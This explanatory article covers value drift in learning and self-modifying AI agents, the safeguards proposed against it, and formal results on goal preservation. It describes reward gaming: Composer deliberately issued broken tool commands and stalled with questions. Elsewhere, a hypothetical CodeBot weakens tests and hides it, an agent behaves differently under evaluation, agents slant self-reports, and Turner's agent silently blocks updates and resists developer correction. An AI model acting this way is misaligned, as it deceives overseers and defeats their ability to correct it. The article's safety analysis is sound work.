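# Value drift in self-modifying learning agents: sandbox trials, interpretability checks and rollback as safeguards

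## How a learning agent can come to want something else

Value drift is a lasting change in an artificial agent's values that is caused by learning and is not acceptable by some chosen standard, such as the agent's earlier values or its developers' intent. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Value drift matters most for agents that keep learning after release, because experience that makes an agent better at its work can also change what it works towards. A self-modifying agent is one whose own actions or experience cause, select or write such changes. Proposed safeguards include testing a change on an isolated copy, inspecting the network's inner workings, restoring an older version, and committing in advance to restore it.

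### Weights, updates and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts some of the numbers in that calculation, called weights or parameters, and these determine how the model behaves. A large model has billions of them. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives three examples (-0.180, -0.080 and 0.191) and adds that even a specialist would struggle to tell from such numbers what a model does.

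An update is any lasting change that learning makes to an agent. Some updates change the agent's weights, while others change only its stored notes, tools or instructions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state that developers can later restore.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published a clear account of how a weight update works. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or ignores it. Jackson and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward, the score that training tries to raise: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

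0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore speak up when it puts the chance above a quarter and otherwise stay silent. To move the model in that direction, Cursor estimates the gradient of the average reward *J*:

∇*J*(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) · *R*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action, *R* is the reward it received, π is the probability the model gave to that action, θ is the model's weights, and E is an average over many cases. Training nudges every weight in the direction that makes rewarded actions more likely and punished ones less likely.

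Tab has to learn from this both what good code looks like, which is a skill, and a threshold for interrupting a person, which is closer to a preference. Both end up in θ, and nobody assigns separate weights to knowledge and preferences. Jackson and Jain presume that the model forms some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, but they leave that to the optimiser.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights", so learning that overwrites old skills can also overwrite the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Developers can freeze most of the network and train only a small add-on, but the add-on still feeds into the model's whole output, so this does not limit which behaviours can change.

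A small edit can have a large effect. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a set of 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra was repairing a known bug, so a model without such a bug might well change less.

### Four grades of persistence

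How long a lesson lasts depends on where the agent stores it. In the 2026 preprint *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe a learning system by an internal state *z*, which can include the conversation so far, stored memories and the weights. The system draws its answer to an input *x* from a distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen model, *z* never changes, so the same input always produces the same distribution of answers. In the three levels of continual learning, which they label CL1 to CL3, different parts of *z* can change.

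| Grade | What changes | How long it lasts | What people can read or delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | Each query starts afresh | No lesson accumulates, so there is none to remove |
| In-context learning (CL1) | The text in the model's current context window | Until the session ends | The conversation is readable text, and a new session starts without it |
| Stored memory (CL2) | Notes, files or a database outside the model | Across sessions | People can open and delete entries, so far as the product shows them |
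| Changing weights (CL3) | The weights, or the agent's architecture | Across sessions | Developers can print the numbers, but have no reliable way to find and remove one lesson |

Suppose a programmer tells CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post, to stop using an outdated library. If CodeBot is frozen, the programmer has to repeat the instruction with every request. With in-context learning, CodeBot complies for the rest of the session. With stored memory, it writes the instruction to a file that it reads in later sessions, and the programmer can delete that line when the advice goes out of date. If the correction goes into the weights, CodeBot becomes less inclined to use the library, and the programmer has no line to delete. The Initiative compares correcting a bad document to fixing a reference, and correcting a bad lesson in the weights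 to brain surgery.

Stored memory is less neatly organized in real products than in the table. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users that the memory summary they can read may omit details, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory created from it. The option "Don't mention this again" hides a fact but leaves its source in place.

A single agent can also learn at several levels at once, and its stored memory or weight changes may apply to one user or to all users. A bad lesson affects only one programmer if it is stored in that programmer's notes, but it affects every user of the model if it is stored in shared weights.

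### Value drift and its lookalikes

An agent's values are the outcomes and rules that its choices consistently favour across situations, regardless of how skilled it is at pursuing them. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly distinguish capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. Propensities are broader than values because they include traits such as conversational style, so a CodeBot that becomes chattier has changed a propensity but probably not its values.

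Suppose that when CodeBot is released, it responds to a failing test by fixing the faulty code, and admits when it can't fix it. Its users accept or reject each edit, and training rewards accepted edits.

If CodeBot's values have drifted, then six months after release it often makes a failing test pass by weakening the test, and leaves this out of its summary, because users are quick to accept a clean result. It does this for different users and in different programming languages, even in new conversations. When a user insists that it repair the underlying code, it does so as well as ever. The release-day checkpoint repairs the code in response to the same ordinary request, without the user having to insist. CodeBot has therefore kept its skill, but its choice has changed in a lasting way that the developers would not endorse.

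A loss of skill can leave the user with equally broken software. CodeBot might spend months on projects in one language and get worse at another, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It still tries to fix the underlying code, but it gets the repair wrong, reports that the test still fails, and does no better when the user insists. Its preferences have not changed, and more training or a better tool would probably fix the problem.

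Training can also give an agent the wrong goal from the start. If CodeBot was already weakening tests on release day, a comparison with the release-day checkpoint will show no change, and restoring that checkpoint will restore the habit. Developers can find the fault only by comparing CodeBot's behaviour with what they intended. This case can look a lot like drift, because a wrong goal may stay hidden until circumstances bring it out. Maybe CodeBot always aimed at passing tests, but early users never gave it permission to edit the test files. When someone grants the permission months later, its behaviour changes abruptly even though its values are the same. The old checkpoint would also weaken the tests if given that permission, so running it would distinguish this case from drift.

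An agent can lapse within one long conversation without changing in any lasting way. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent with permission to modify certain files that gradually strays into forbidden directories. In the paper's experiments, agents ran a simulated stock portfolio under a goal from their opening instructions, such as low emissions, while emails and news items pushed them toward a competing goal, such as profit. All four models strayed to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added tools, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. These are 2024 models, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The models' weights did not change during the experiments, so a new session would have started without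 the drift. The equivalent for CodeBot would be an edit outside its permitted folder in the fifth hour of a session, with no repeat the next morning. But if CodeBot saved a note during that session that this user allows edits anywhere, the lapse would become an update, because the next session would load the note.

Finally, an agent may behave very differently because it has got better at pursuing the same goal. Say CodeBot starts declining quick fixes to the payment system because it has learned that they cause bugs later. The release-day version would make the same choice if it had the same information, though users may find CodeBot changed, even stubborn.

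It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent has come to want something else. Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' reactions, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two unintended habits that Composer learned from this training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer began deliberately issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not lower its reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. To a user this second habit would look like care, and Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward counteracted the habit, and without intervention the rate of editing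 would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues report unwanted habits in particular situations but do not test whether a broader preference lay behind them. The episode is therefore good evidence that learning from users can shift a deployed model's dispositions in ways nobody chose, but rather weak evidence that its values changed. Later experiments measure such shifts more directly, though which changes count as value drift also depends on who sets the standard.

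### Why evaluations expire

Developers of frozen models train a model M, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. They repeat these steps for each later version. The later steps depend on freezing, because it ensures that users get the same M that evaluators tested and reported on. The tests may still miss bad values in M, but use cannot change its weights after the evaluation.

If CodeBot's weights move with each day's feedback, its users meet M′, then M″, and so on. The report remains true of M, which is no longer what anyone is using. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three ways in which the gap could open, all of them hypothetical:

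- CodeBot learns from security researchers with legitimate questions, and so picks up techniques for attacking software that it lacked when evaluators checked.
- Users push back on refusals, often with good reason, and CodeBot learns that giving way pleases people. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a test, and behaves more cautiously when it meets them.

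The added attack skills make the old report wrong even if the system's values have not changed, so an evaluation can become outdated without value drift. Monitoring after release does not fully solve this problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate their monitors on the released version, so a monitor may miss a kind of failure that the system acquired later.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retest a general-purpose system after every update if it learns separately from each user, because there would be too many versions and tasks to cover. The Initiative also worries that the model could train on the tests and learn to pass them. Evaluators can address part of this problem by switching learning off during the test, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend. They would still have to decide how much a system can learn after passing a test before the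 result no longer applies, and there is no mature theory for deciding this.

Cursor's practice falls between the two arrangements. It collects user reactions to one Composer checkpoint, adjusts all the weights, runs the result through its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor is still training, freezing, evaluating and deploying, because users talk to a fixed checkpoint between releases. Each evaluation therefore stays valid until the next release, but it has to be finished within hours, while other developers have had months. Jackson and colleagues name only one of the suites, Cursor's own CursorBench, and say the tests are meant to catch a version that has got worse. A check for regressions in coding could easily pass a model that had become better at coding but less honest.

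### What deployed systems do now

As of late November 2026, the best-known assistants mostly remember by storing text. ChatGPT's current memory system, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, runs a background process that distils past chats into memories and supplies them as context in new conversations. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes instruction files that users write and "auto memory" notes that Claude writes from users' corrections. Claude reads both at the start of every conversation, as context and not as enforced rules.

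OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. This differs from learning during the conversation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that the models behind ChatGPT and Claude did not learn from their conversations with users, and that feedback changed the weights only through separate training of a later version. It also complained that companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

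Cursor is the clear exception among these products. Jackson and Jain reported in 2025 that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather data for the next step. Composer followed in 2026. Both are specialised coding models, and Cursor's engineers choose the reward and run the release process.

That human role may explain why the Chinese technology press seems to disagree. According to 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), almost all agent products keep their experience outside the weights, and by July 2026 no team had fully built a loop in which a deployed model acts, finds a learning signal in the outcome and uses it to update its own weights. Several companies are trying to do this. Mind Lab's Macaron V1 keeps a large model frozen and stores new learning in small add-ons. Richard Sutton, a pioneer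 of learning from reward, founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build agents that learn continually.

Research has gone further than products. In a preprint of 16 November 2026, described in The Rio Times, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let an open model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights without any training. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody appears to have replicated the result. Fan, Liu and colleagues also call for a person to approve every new version such a system makes of itself.

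## The proposal: test, inspect, revert, and commit to reverting

In 2022, four years before Fan, Liu and colleagues called for human approval, the alignment researcher Alex Turner imagined an agent that approves its own new versions. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* is a story, told in some technical detail, about training an AI to care about diamonds. It discusses the safeguards because the agent wants to keep caring about diamonds while it learns.

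Turner chose diamonds because they are far simpler than human values but still pose the problem of getting an AI to want a particular thing in the real world. He warns that he made up many of the details and doesn't expect advanced AI to arrive this way. He offers the story as a template that might work. The story appears in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series by Quintin Pope, Turner and colleagues, straight after an essay on avoiding value drift.

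### How the agent comes to want diamonds

Turner uses "shard" to mean a learned influence on decisions that is active in some situations and favours some outcome. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives a human example. Someone sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a friendship shard, which influences their decisions when there is a friend to see and is mostly inactive otherwise.

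The Alignment Forum's entry on *shard theory* applies the same idea to artificial networks. It defines a shard as a computation that steers behaviour in certain contexts, and says that reward strengthens the circuits behind it, so similar inputs activate it more readily next time. Cursor's Tab model learns this way.

Turner's agent starts as a large network that already has many concepts, including that of a diamond, and has learned to control a robot by imitating people. Training then rewards it for approaching diamonds and penalises it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner expects the simplest change that fits these rewards to be a rule like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it". The tasks get harder and come to include chess games and mazes, but each ends near a diamond, and the rule gradually develops into something that plans.

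Alongside the diamond shard, the agent acquires a power-seeking shard, because gaining resources helps with most tasks. It also acquires shards for playing games and weaker ones for reward and human approval. The diamond shard ends up strongest because diamonds are present at every reward.

The agent also keeps learning to predict what it will observe next. Its own choices affect what it observes, so it needs to model those choices. Turner compares the agent to a person who wants pretzels only when standing near a bag of them. If they don't know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they'll walk past the bag and out of the house. In the same way, the agent learns what activates its shards, then how training changes them, and eventually that an update could leave it caring less about diamonds.

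From then on, the agent has a reason to be careful about changes to its values. It judges plans by how many diamonds they lead to, and a plan that makes its later self indifferent to diamonds leads to fewer of them. Nate Soares disputes this step in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022) because he sees no reason why an agent that reflects on its many shards should settle on diamonds.

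If Turner is right, the agent now has an alignment problem of its own, because it also wants to get smarter and that takes updates. Turner splits the problem into three parts:

- Updates can weaken a value. Seeking power keeps paying off, so training keeps strengthening the power-seeking shard relative to the diamond shard. The agent's successors may therefore have other values, whether they are later checkpoints of the same network or new versions that the agent writes itself.
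- New situations can activate other shards. The diamond shard may govern the agent's behaviour in training, while the world outside offers more occasions for seeking power.
- A shard may favour a sudden self-modification that strengthens that same shard at the expense of the rest. Turner calls this an internal coup.

### The procedure

Turner presents the safeguards as part of a story, not as advice to developers. He covers them in one sentence of the main text, which begins with "possibly", and puts the details in a footnote and an appendix. By then the agent is taking over server farms around the world and preparing to kill everyone. Turner allows this because he only set out to tell a story in which the diamonds get made. The agent protects its values for its own ends, so the procedure is good for people only if those values are already good for them.

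The footnote describes a plan that Turner expects the agent to match or improve on. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Propose an update, such as a change to the weights calculated from a batch of recent experience.
2. Apply the update to a copy of the agent in a sandbox, an isolated simulation, and leave the working agent as it is.
3. Have several copies of the present version watch what the changed copy does.
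4. Inspect the changed network to see what the update altered.
5. Refuse the update if nobody can interpret the change.
6. Adopt the update if the trial and the inspection turn up no drift, and otherwise discard it.
7. Keep backups of earlier versions.
8. If drift comes to light later, restore a backup from before it began.
9. Bind yourself in advance to doing so, through a rule that every update must leave intact: when a tripwire detects drift, the agent rolls back.

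The agent has to make the backup before it adopts the update, and put the binding rule in place before any drift starts. Turner would use the sandbox only for updates where there is reasonable uncertainty about drift. He thinks testing and inspection should rule out sudden, catastrophic drift, and he relies on the backups to deal with subtler drift.

He adds two emergency measures. Because training applies updates in batches, the agent may have time to spot a bad update and cancel it by temporarily setting its learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights) to zero. If a bad update has already gone through, the agent may notice at once and revert it, provided it still wants to.

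Suppose the agent has finished a batch of tasks in which the quickest way to a diamond was to take over some mining machines first. Learning from the batch would make it a better planner but would also strengthen the power-seeking shard, and the agent isn't sure by how much. So it saves a checkpoint, applies the update to a copy, and lets the copy run a simulated mine while four copies of the current version watch.

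In most trials the changed copy gathers more machines than the old version did and digs up more diamonds. But one trial is set on the last day of the simulation, when it's too late for an extra machine to produce anything. The copy has enough fuel either to dig up ten more diamonds or to seize one more machine, and it seizes the machine. The old version would have taken the diamonds. The overseers inspect the network and find that seeing a machine now leads directly to a plan to seize it, where before it did so only through a prediction about diamonds. They understand the change and don't want it, so the agent discards the update. It would also have discarded an update that left large changes the overseers couldn't understand, even though those changes might have been harmless.

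But maybe nobody thought of simulating a last day. The copy passes its trials, the inspection misses the new connection, and the agent adopts the update. A month later, the share of fuel going into digging falls below a set level and sets off a tripwire. The rule now requires the agent to restore the old checkpoint. But the agent has come to like machines for their own sake, and the old version would give some of them up to get more diamonds. The advance commitment is meant for this situation, where the agent has to carry out a rule that it might no longer choose.

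### What the agent could know about itself

The appendix explains why Turner thinks an AI would be better at guarding against its own value drift than people are at aligning AI. The AI has, or will eventually have, the ability to read, change and run its own weights. It can also see the code of its learning process, its training data and logs, and its earlier checkpoints. It can back itself up and run experiments on copies.

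The agent can also introspect to some degree, because it has learned to predict its own decisions. Turner imagines it combining this with measurement. For example, it might guess that a certain circuit made it approach a gem, then record that circuit's activity to see if the guess was right. He compares this to doing precise neuroscience on oneself. Human researchers have to work out from outside which concepts a network uses, and Turner expects this to be much less difficult for the agent.

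Finally, the agent's successors are modified versions of itself. An agent that understands its present values, concepts and update process can reasonably expect to understand what the next version will want. People who build AI, by contrast, are trying to predict minds with a completely different architecture from their own.

Some of these advantages are weaker than others. The agent's developers already have access to the weights, logs and checkpoints, and they decide how much of these the agent sees. Access also doesn't guarantee understanding, as the models that damaged themselves in Fan, Liu and colleagues' experiment show. So Turner's case rests mainly on introspection and on the similarity between successive versions of the agent. He argues for both from how such an agent would learn, but in 2022 he had no experimental evidence that an agent's account of its own values is accurate enough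 to catch drift.

An overseer that thinks like the changed copy may follow its reasoning easily, but may also find the copy's mistakes convincing.

### What has to be true for it to work

The procedure relies on at least eight assumptions.

1. The present values are worth keeping. Every comparison is with a reference version, so if that version has the wrong values the procedure will protect them. In the comments under the essay, the researcher John Wentworth pointed out that people give out the rewards, and that a convincing fake diamond would fool them. The agent might then learn to value whatever looks like a diamond to a person. Turner replied that many other rewards would do nothing for such a shard, so he expected it to stay weak. If he is wrong about that, the agent will one day take great care to preserve its taste for good fakes. The agent also can't guard its values until it understands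 its own training, and until then they depend on the rewards alone.

2. The agent, or whoever runs the safeguards, wants to keep those values and acts on it. Knowing that something will change you isn't always enough to avoid it. A comment under the essay describes deciding not to open a webpage because it would cause an unwanted change in values, and sometimes opening it anyway. A smart agent that cares about diamonds might likewise give in to temptation.

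3. Someone can define drift and measure it. A tripwire needs a quantity and a threshold, and Turner supplies neither. One of his own open questions shows why this is hard. The agent may believe that it is a robot and then discover that it is a program spread across a server farm. It has always valued being near diamonds, but it's unclear what "near" means for a program in several buildings. If the agent settles on a new meaning, one overseer could call that drift and another could call it a correction.

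4. The trial resembles real use. The comment that mentions the webpage also imagines an update after which the agent would stop pursuing diamonds if it saw a red object. A simulation without red objects would show nothing wrong. The commenter admits that the example is unrealistic, but puts the chance of finding a better one at 70%.

5. The overseers are sound. They need to share the values that they are checking for, report what they see, and keep up with a copy that may be cleverer than they are. Using several copies of one version helps less than it seems to, because they have the same blind spots. If one of them doesn't think of a red object, the other three probably won't either.

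6. Someone can read the network's internals. Inspection could find the red-object trigger without ever showing the copy a red object, but only if the overseers can recognise such a trigger in the weights. They also have to keep their tools out of training. Another commenter under Turner's essay warned that interpretability tools become useless as safeguards once developers use them as targets, since the network would then be learning to look right to the tools.

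7. The backup restores everything that matters. Old weights don't bring back deleted notes or old instructions, and the agent may have acted on its changed values in the meantime. In the mining example, rollback restores the taste for diamonds but leaves the agent in possession of the machines it seized.

8. The decision to revert survives the drift. The changed agent must still obey the rule, or something outside the agent must enforce it.

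Some of these components can fail without the whole proposal failing. A poor simulation matters less if the overseers can read the network well, and a backup gives some protection when the trial and the inspection both miss something. The definition of drift is harder to do without, because the overseers, the inspection and the tripwire all depend on it. If the definition is bad, an agent with excellent tools will reliably keep the wrong things constant.

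### When developers run the safeguards

Developers can follow the same steps without asking the agent to care about its own values. CodeBot's developers could apply a week of feedback to a copy and give the copy a simulated project full of failing tests. People and other models could then check whether the copy repairs the code or weakens the tests. The developers could also look for suspicious changes in the network and keep the release-day checkpoint in storage.

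The most important difference is which values the procedure protects. An agent that guards its present values can judge a new version only by those values. If CodeBot was already weakening tests on release day, it would treat an update that fixed the habit as drift and reject it. Developers can compare both versions with what they intended and accept the fix. They don't need the present values to be good, as long as they can tell what good values would look like.

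Reverting also now depends on whether the company is willing to hold back an update that improves its product, rather than on whether the agent wants to stay the same. Turner's agent is unusual in that it has removed its competitors and can take as long as it needs over each change. Cursor's five-hour release cycle leaves far less time, and a company in that position may find it hard to discard a better-performing version just because part of the change is difficult to interpret.

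Developers are worse placed than the agent to understand what an update did. They can open the network but can't introspect on its behalf, and if they ask the agent, they have to trust its answer. The trial itself also becomes less trustworthy if the agent knows that people are judging it and has reasons to please them. One reader of Soares's post suggested creating a million agents with slightly different reward functions, studying which came closest to valuing diamonds, and repeating the process with what they had learned. The same reader then realized that the agents that seemed better might just be better liars, and concluded that the plan would depend on reliable interpretability tools. Turner's agent could have the same problem with a changed copy of itself, but it hopes to rely on knowing how such a copy thinks. Developers can, however, choose overseers that differ from the agent and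 from one another, which should reduce shared blind spots.

Rollback is easier if the developers control the servers and the stored checkpoints, because they can restore last month's CodeBot whatever this month's CodeBot would prefer. The commitment to revert then has to be kept by the company rather than by the changed agent, and people there may have become attached to the new version or to the money it brings in. Rollback also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the backups. The assumptions about measuring drift and about what a backup restores are much the same whoever is in charge.

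The two versions can also conflict. Turner's agent might build hidden overrides into its own training or "silently" set its learning rate to zero. This makes sense for the agent because it prevents a bad update. But its developers' attempts to correct its values would also change what it wants, so the agent has no reason to treat them differently from accidents of training. An agent that is good at preventing its own drift could therefore be bad at corrigibility, the readiness to let developers correct, retrain or stop it.

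A compromise would be to let the agent inspect its updates and report on them, while the developers keep the backups and decide what to adopt. They would get some benefit from its knowledge of itself without giving it a veto. They would still need to check its reports, because an agent that wanted to keep or avoid an update could slant its report.

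## Whether an agent would protect its present values

An agent that slants its report to avoid an update must already want to avoid the update. The usual reason for expecting advanced agents to want this comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argues that a sufficiently advanced AI of almost any design will protect its goals from modification unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Turner relied on the same reasoning when he had his agent protect its desire for diamonds.

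### Judging a change by the goal it would replace

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal, and it picks the actions that it expects to achieve that goal best.
2. It can predict, at least roughly, how a change to itself would affect what it does later.
3. A future self with a different goal would work towards that goal, and so would usually achieve less of the present one.
4. In deciding whether to make the change, the agent judges the results by the goal it has now.

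If all four hold, the agent will usually avoid the change, even though its future self would be content. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro's presentation of the paper, describes an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. After the change, the agent would welcome the fires, but it still loves books when it decides whether to listen to the arsonist, so it considers a future full of fires terrible.

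An agent may resist a new goal even if it keeps its old one. The chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro also expects these agents to want to improve themselves. A faster algorithm helps an agent for the rest of its existence, but a subtle mistake in its goals does harm for just as long. He therefore thinks agents will study themselves closely and work out exactly what their goals are before they change anything. Turner's safeguards depend on the agent having roughly this attitude to changing itself.

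The argument fails when changing the goal is a good way to achieve it. Omohundro gives the artificial example of an agent that wants its stored goal to read zero for as long as possible, which it can achieve only by overwriting that goal. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. More realistically, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and let its rivals see this so that they leave it alone, a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds bargains in which an agent agrees to change its goals. An agent that has run out of money might accept payment to promote a company's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. The agent judges each bargain by its old goals and accepts because it expects the alternative to be worse.

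### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed mathematically the argument that an agent would protect its present values, and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

Their agent has a utility function *u*, which scores events from 0 to 1 at every step, and a policy π, which picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. It also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step, which can always be the one it has now.

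The three kinds of agent put different values *Q* on an action *a*:

Hedonistic: *Q*(*a*) = E[ *u*′(*h*) + γ*V*(*h*, π) ]

Ignorant: *Q*(*a*) = E[ *u*(*h*) + γ*V*ᵤ(*h*, π) ]

Realistic: *Q*(*a*) = E[ *u*(*h*) + γ*V*ᵤ(*h*, π′) ]

Here *h* is the history once the environment has responded to the action, and E is an average over the possible responses. *u* is the present utility function, and *u*′ is the one the action installs. π is the present policy, and π′ is the policy the agent will follow after the action. *V* is the value of everything later, which the agent calculates by applying the same rule at each step. The subscript in *V*ᵤ means that the agent keeps scoring by its present utility function however far ahead it looks. The hedonistic agent instead scores each later step by the utility function it will have by then.

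Suppose an agent values diamonds, and can rewrite its utility function so that it gives full marks whatever happens. If it keeps its present values, it will dig up 10 diamonds. If it changes them, it will lose interest in digging and come across only 2, but the new standard will give it a score of 100. (Dividing all of these scores by the same number, to fit the scale from 0 to 1, wouldn't alter any choice. The example leaves out discounting.)

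| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of changing | What it does | Diamonds it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Changes its values | 2 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Could do either | 10 or 2 |
| Realistic | 10 | 2 | Keeps its values | 10 |

The hedonistic agent compares 10 points by the old standard with 100 by the new one. The ignorant agent correctly judges both futures by diamonds, but assumes that it will go on digging however it modifies itself, so it sees no difference between the options. Only the realistic agent predicts that it would stop digging under the new standard, and counts the missing diamonds as a loss.

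Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to install a utility function that always returns 1, since this earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it do this. It then has no reason to win at chess and only needs to stop anyone from changing it back, so it would be a very bad choice to manage its own backups.

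Every policy the realistic agent adopts will provably choose actions that are as good, by its original utility function, as the ones its first policy would have chosen. Suppose a new policy would act worse than the present one after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so installing the new policy has a lower expected value than keeping the present one. An agent that always takes the best action therefore won't install it, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. It might also adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations it will never reach.

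In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proved that an agent won't modify its utility function, but he assumed that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result also holds for ignorant agents, because an agent that leaves itself unchanged whenever its options tie will keep its values even if it doesn't understand why it should. Their own theorem doesn't need this tie-breaking rule, so it comes closer to showing that nothing can go wrong.

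Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. This makes Omohundro's argument more precise, but it's rather weak evidence about what any real agent will do. Everitt and colleagues say the realistic agent's good performance is nearly tautological, because they defined that agent as one that correctly maximises its original utility. The theorem doesn't establish whether training produces realistic agents, and they worry that agents built to maximise reward at each step would have the hedonistic agent's incentive.

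Their definition of self-modification also leaves out most of what can go wrong in a learning agent. They define a policy as a response to the entire history, so an agent that learns by a fixed method follows a single policy even as its behaviour changes. If CodeBot gradually starts weakening tests because users accept the results, it hasn't self-modified in this sense. The theorem rules out such drift only by assuming that the agent's first policy, including the way it learns, is already the best possible. Turner's agent doesn't fit that assumption, since it takes updates because it isn't yet as capable as it could be.

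A realistic agent that values only diamonds would protect that value only to the extent that doing so gets it more diamonds. Suppose an update would make the agent care partly about sapphires but also make it a much better digger, so that it finds 12 diamonds instead of 10. If it can't get the skill any other way, it will take the update. This wouldn't be drift by the agent's earlier values, because the change gets it more diamonds, but the developers might well consider it drift.

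### When the agent can't foresee what an update will do

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and left relaxing this assumption to later work. It's a large assumption for a neural network, given that some of Fan, Liu and colleagues' models damaged themselves.

An agent that cares about its present values has a reason to protect them, but it may also have good reasons to accept an update that puts them at risk. Suppose there's a 90% chance that an update will only improve the agent's digging, so that it collects 15 diamonds, and a 10% chance that it will also ruin the agent's values, so that it collects 2. The agent accepts because it expects 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 2 = 13.7 diamonds, against 10 if it refuses. If it took ten independent gambles at these odds, its chance of still having its original values would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

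The same numbers show why such an agent might want to test its updates. With a perfect test, it could accept the good version and refuse the bad one, and expect 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 14.5 diamonds, so it should be willing to give up as many as 0.8 diamonds to run the test. A less reliable test would be worth less, and an agent that underestimates the danger will see little reason to test.

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) measured how much value a realistic agent that makes mistakes could lose, in the worst case, from step *t* onwards. They looked separately at agents that choose badly and agents that choose well but have flawed knowledge, such as a slightly wrong utility function or inaccurate beliefs about the environment.

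If each choice can fall short of the best one by up to ε, the worst-case loss is

min( ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ) ),

which grows exponentially until there's nothing left to lose. Discounting is responsible for the growth. From the agent's position at the start, a loss at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) of its size, so an agent that is careless about anything smaller than ε will overlook a later loss of ε/γ^(*t*−1). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step and about 1 by step 23. By step 45 it has reached 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved.

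Mistaken knowledge doesn't compound in this way. An agent whose utility function is off by ε can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 10 with the same numbers, and this limit stays the same at every step. The agent keeps making the best choices by its slightly wrong standard, so it has no reason to make the standard worse. Errors of 0.1 in the agent's beliefs about its environment also cause a constant loss, but by the paper's formula that loss can reach about 9.5 out of 10.

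These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it, both of which make the outcome worse. But they also assume, following Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification, that the agent knows what it is doing to itself even if it is wrong about the world, which helps the agent. An agent that misjudges its own updates could end up more like the ignorant agent in the diamond example, so the reassuring result about mistaken knowledge doesn't obviously apply to it.

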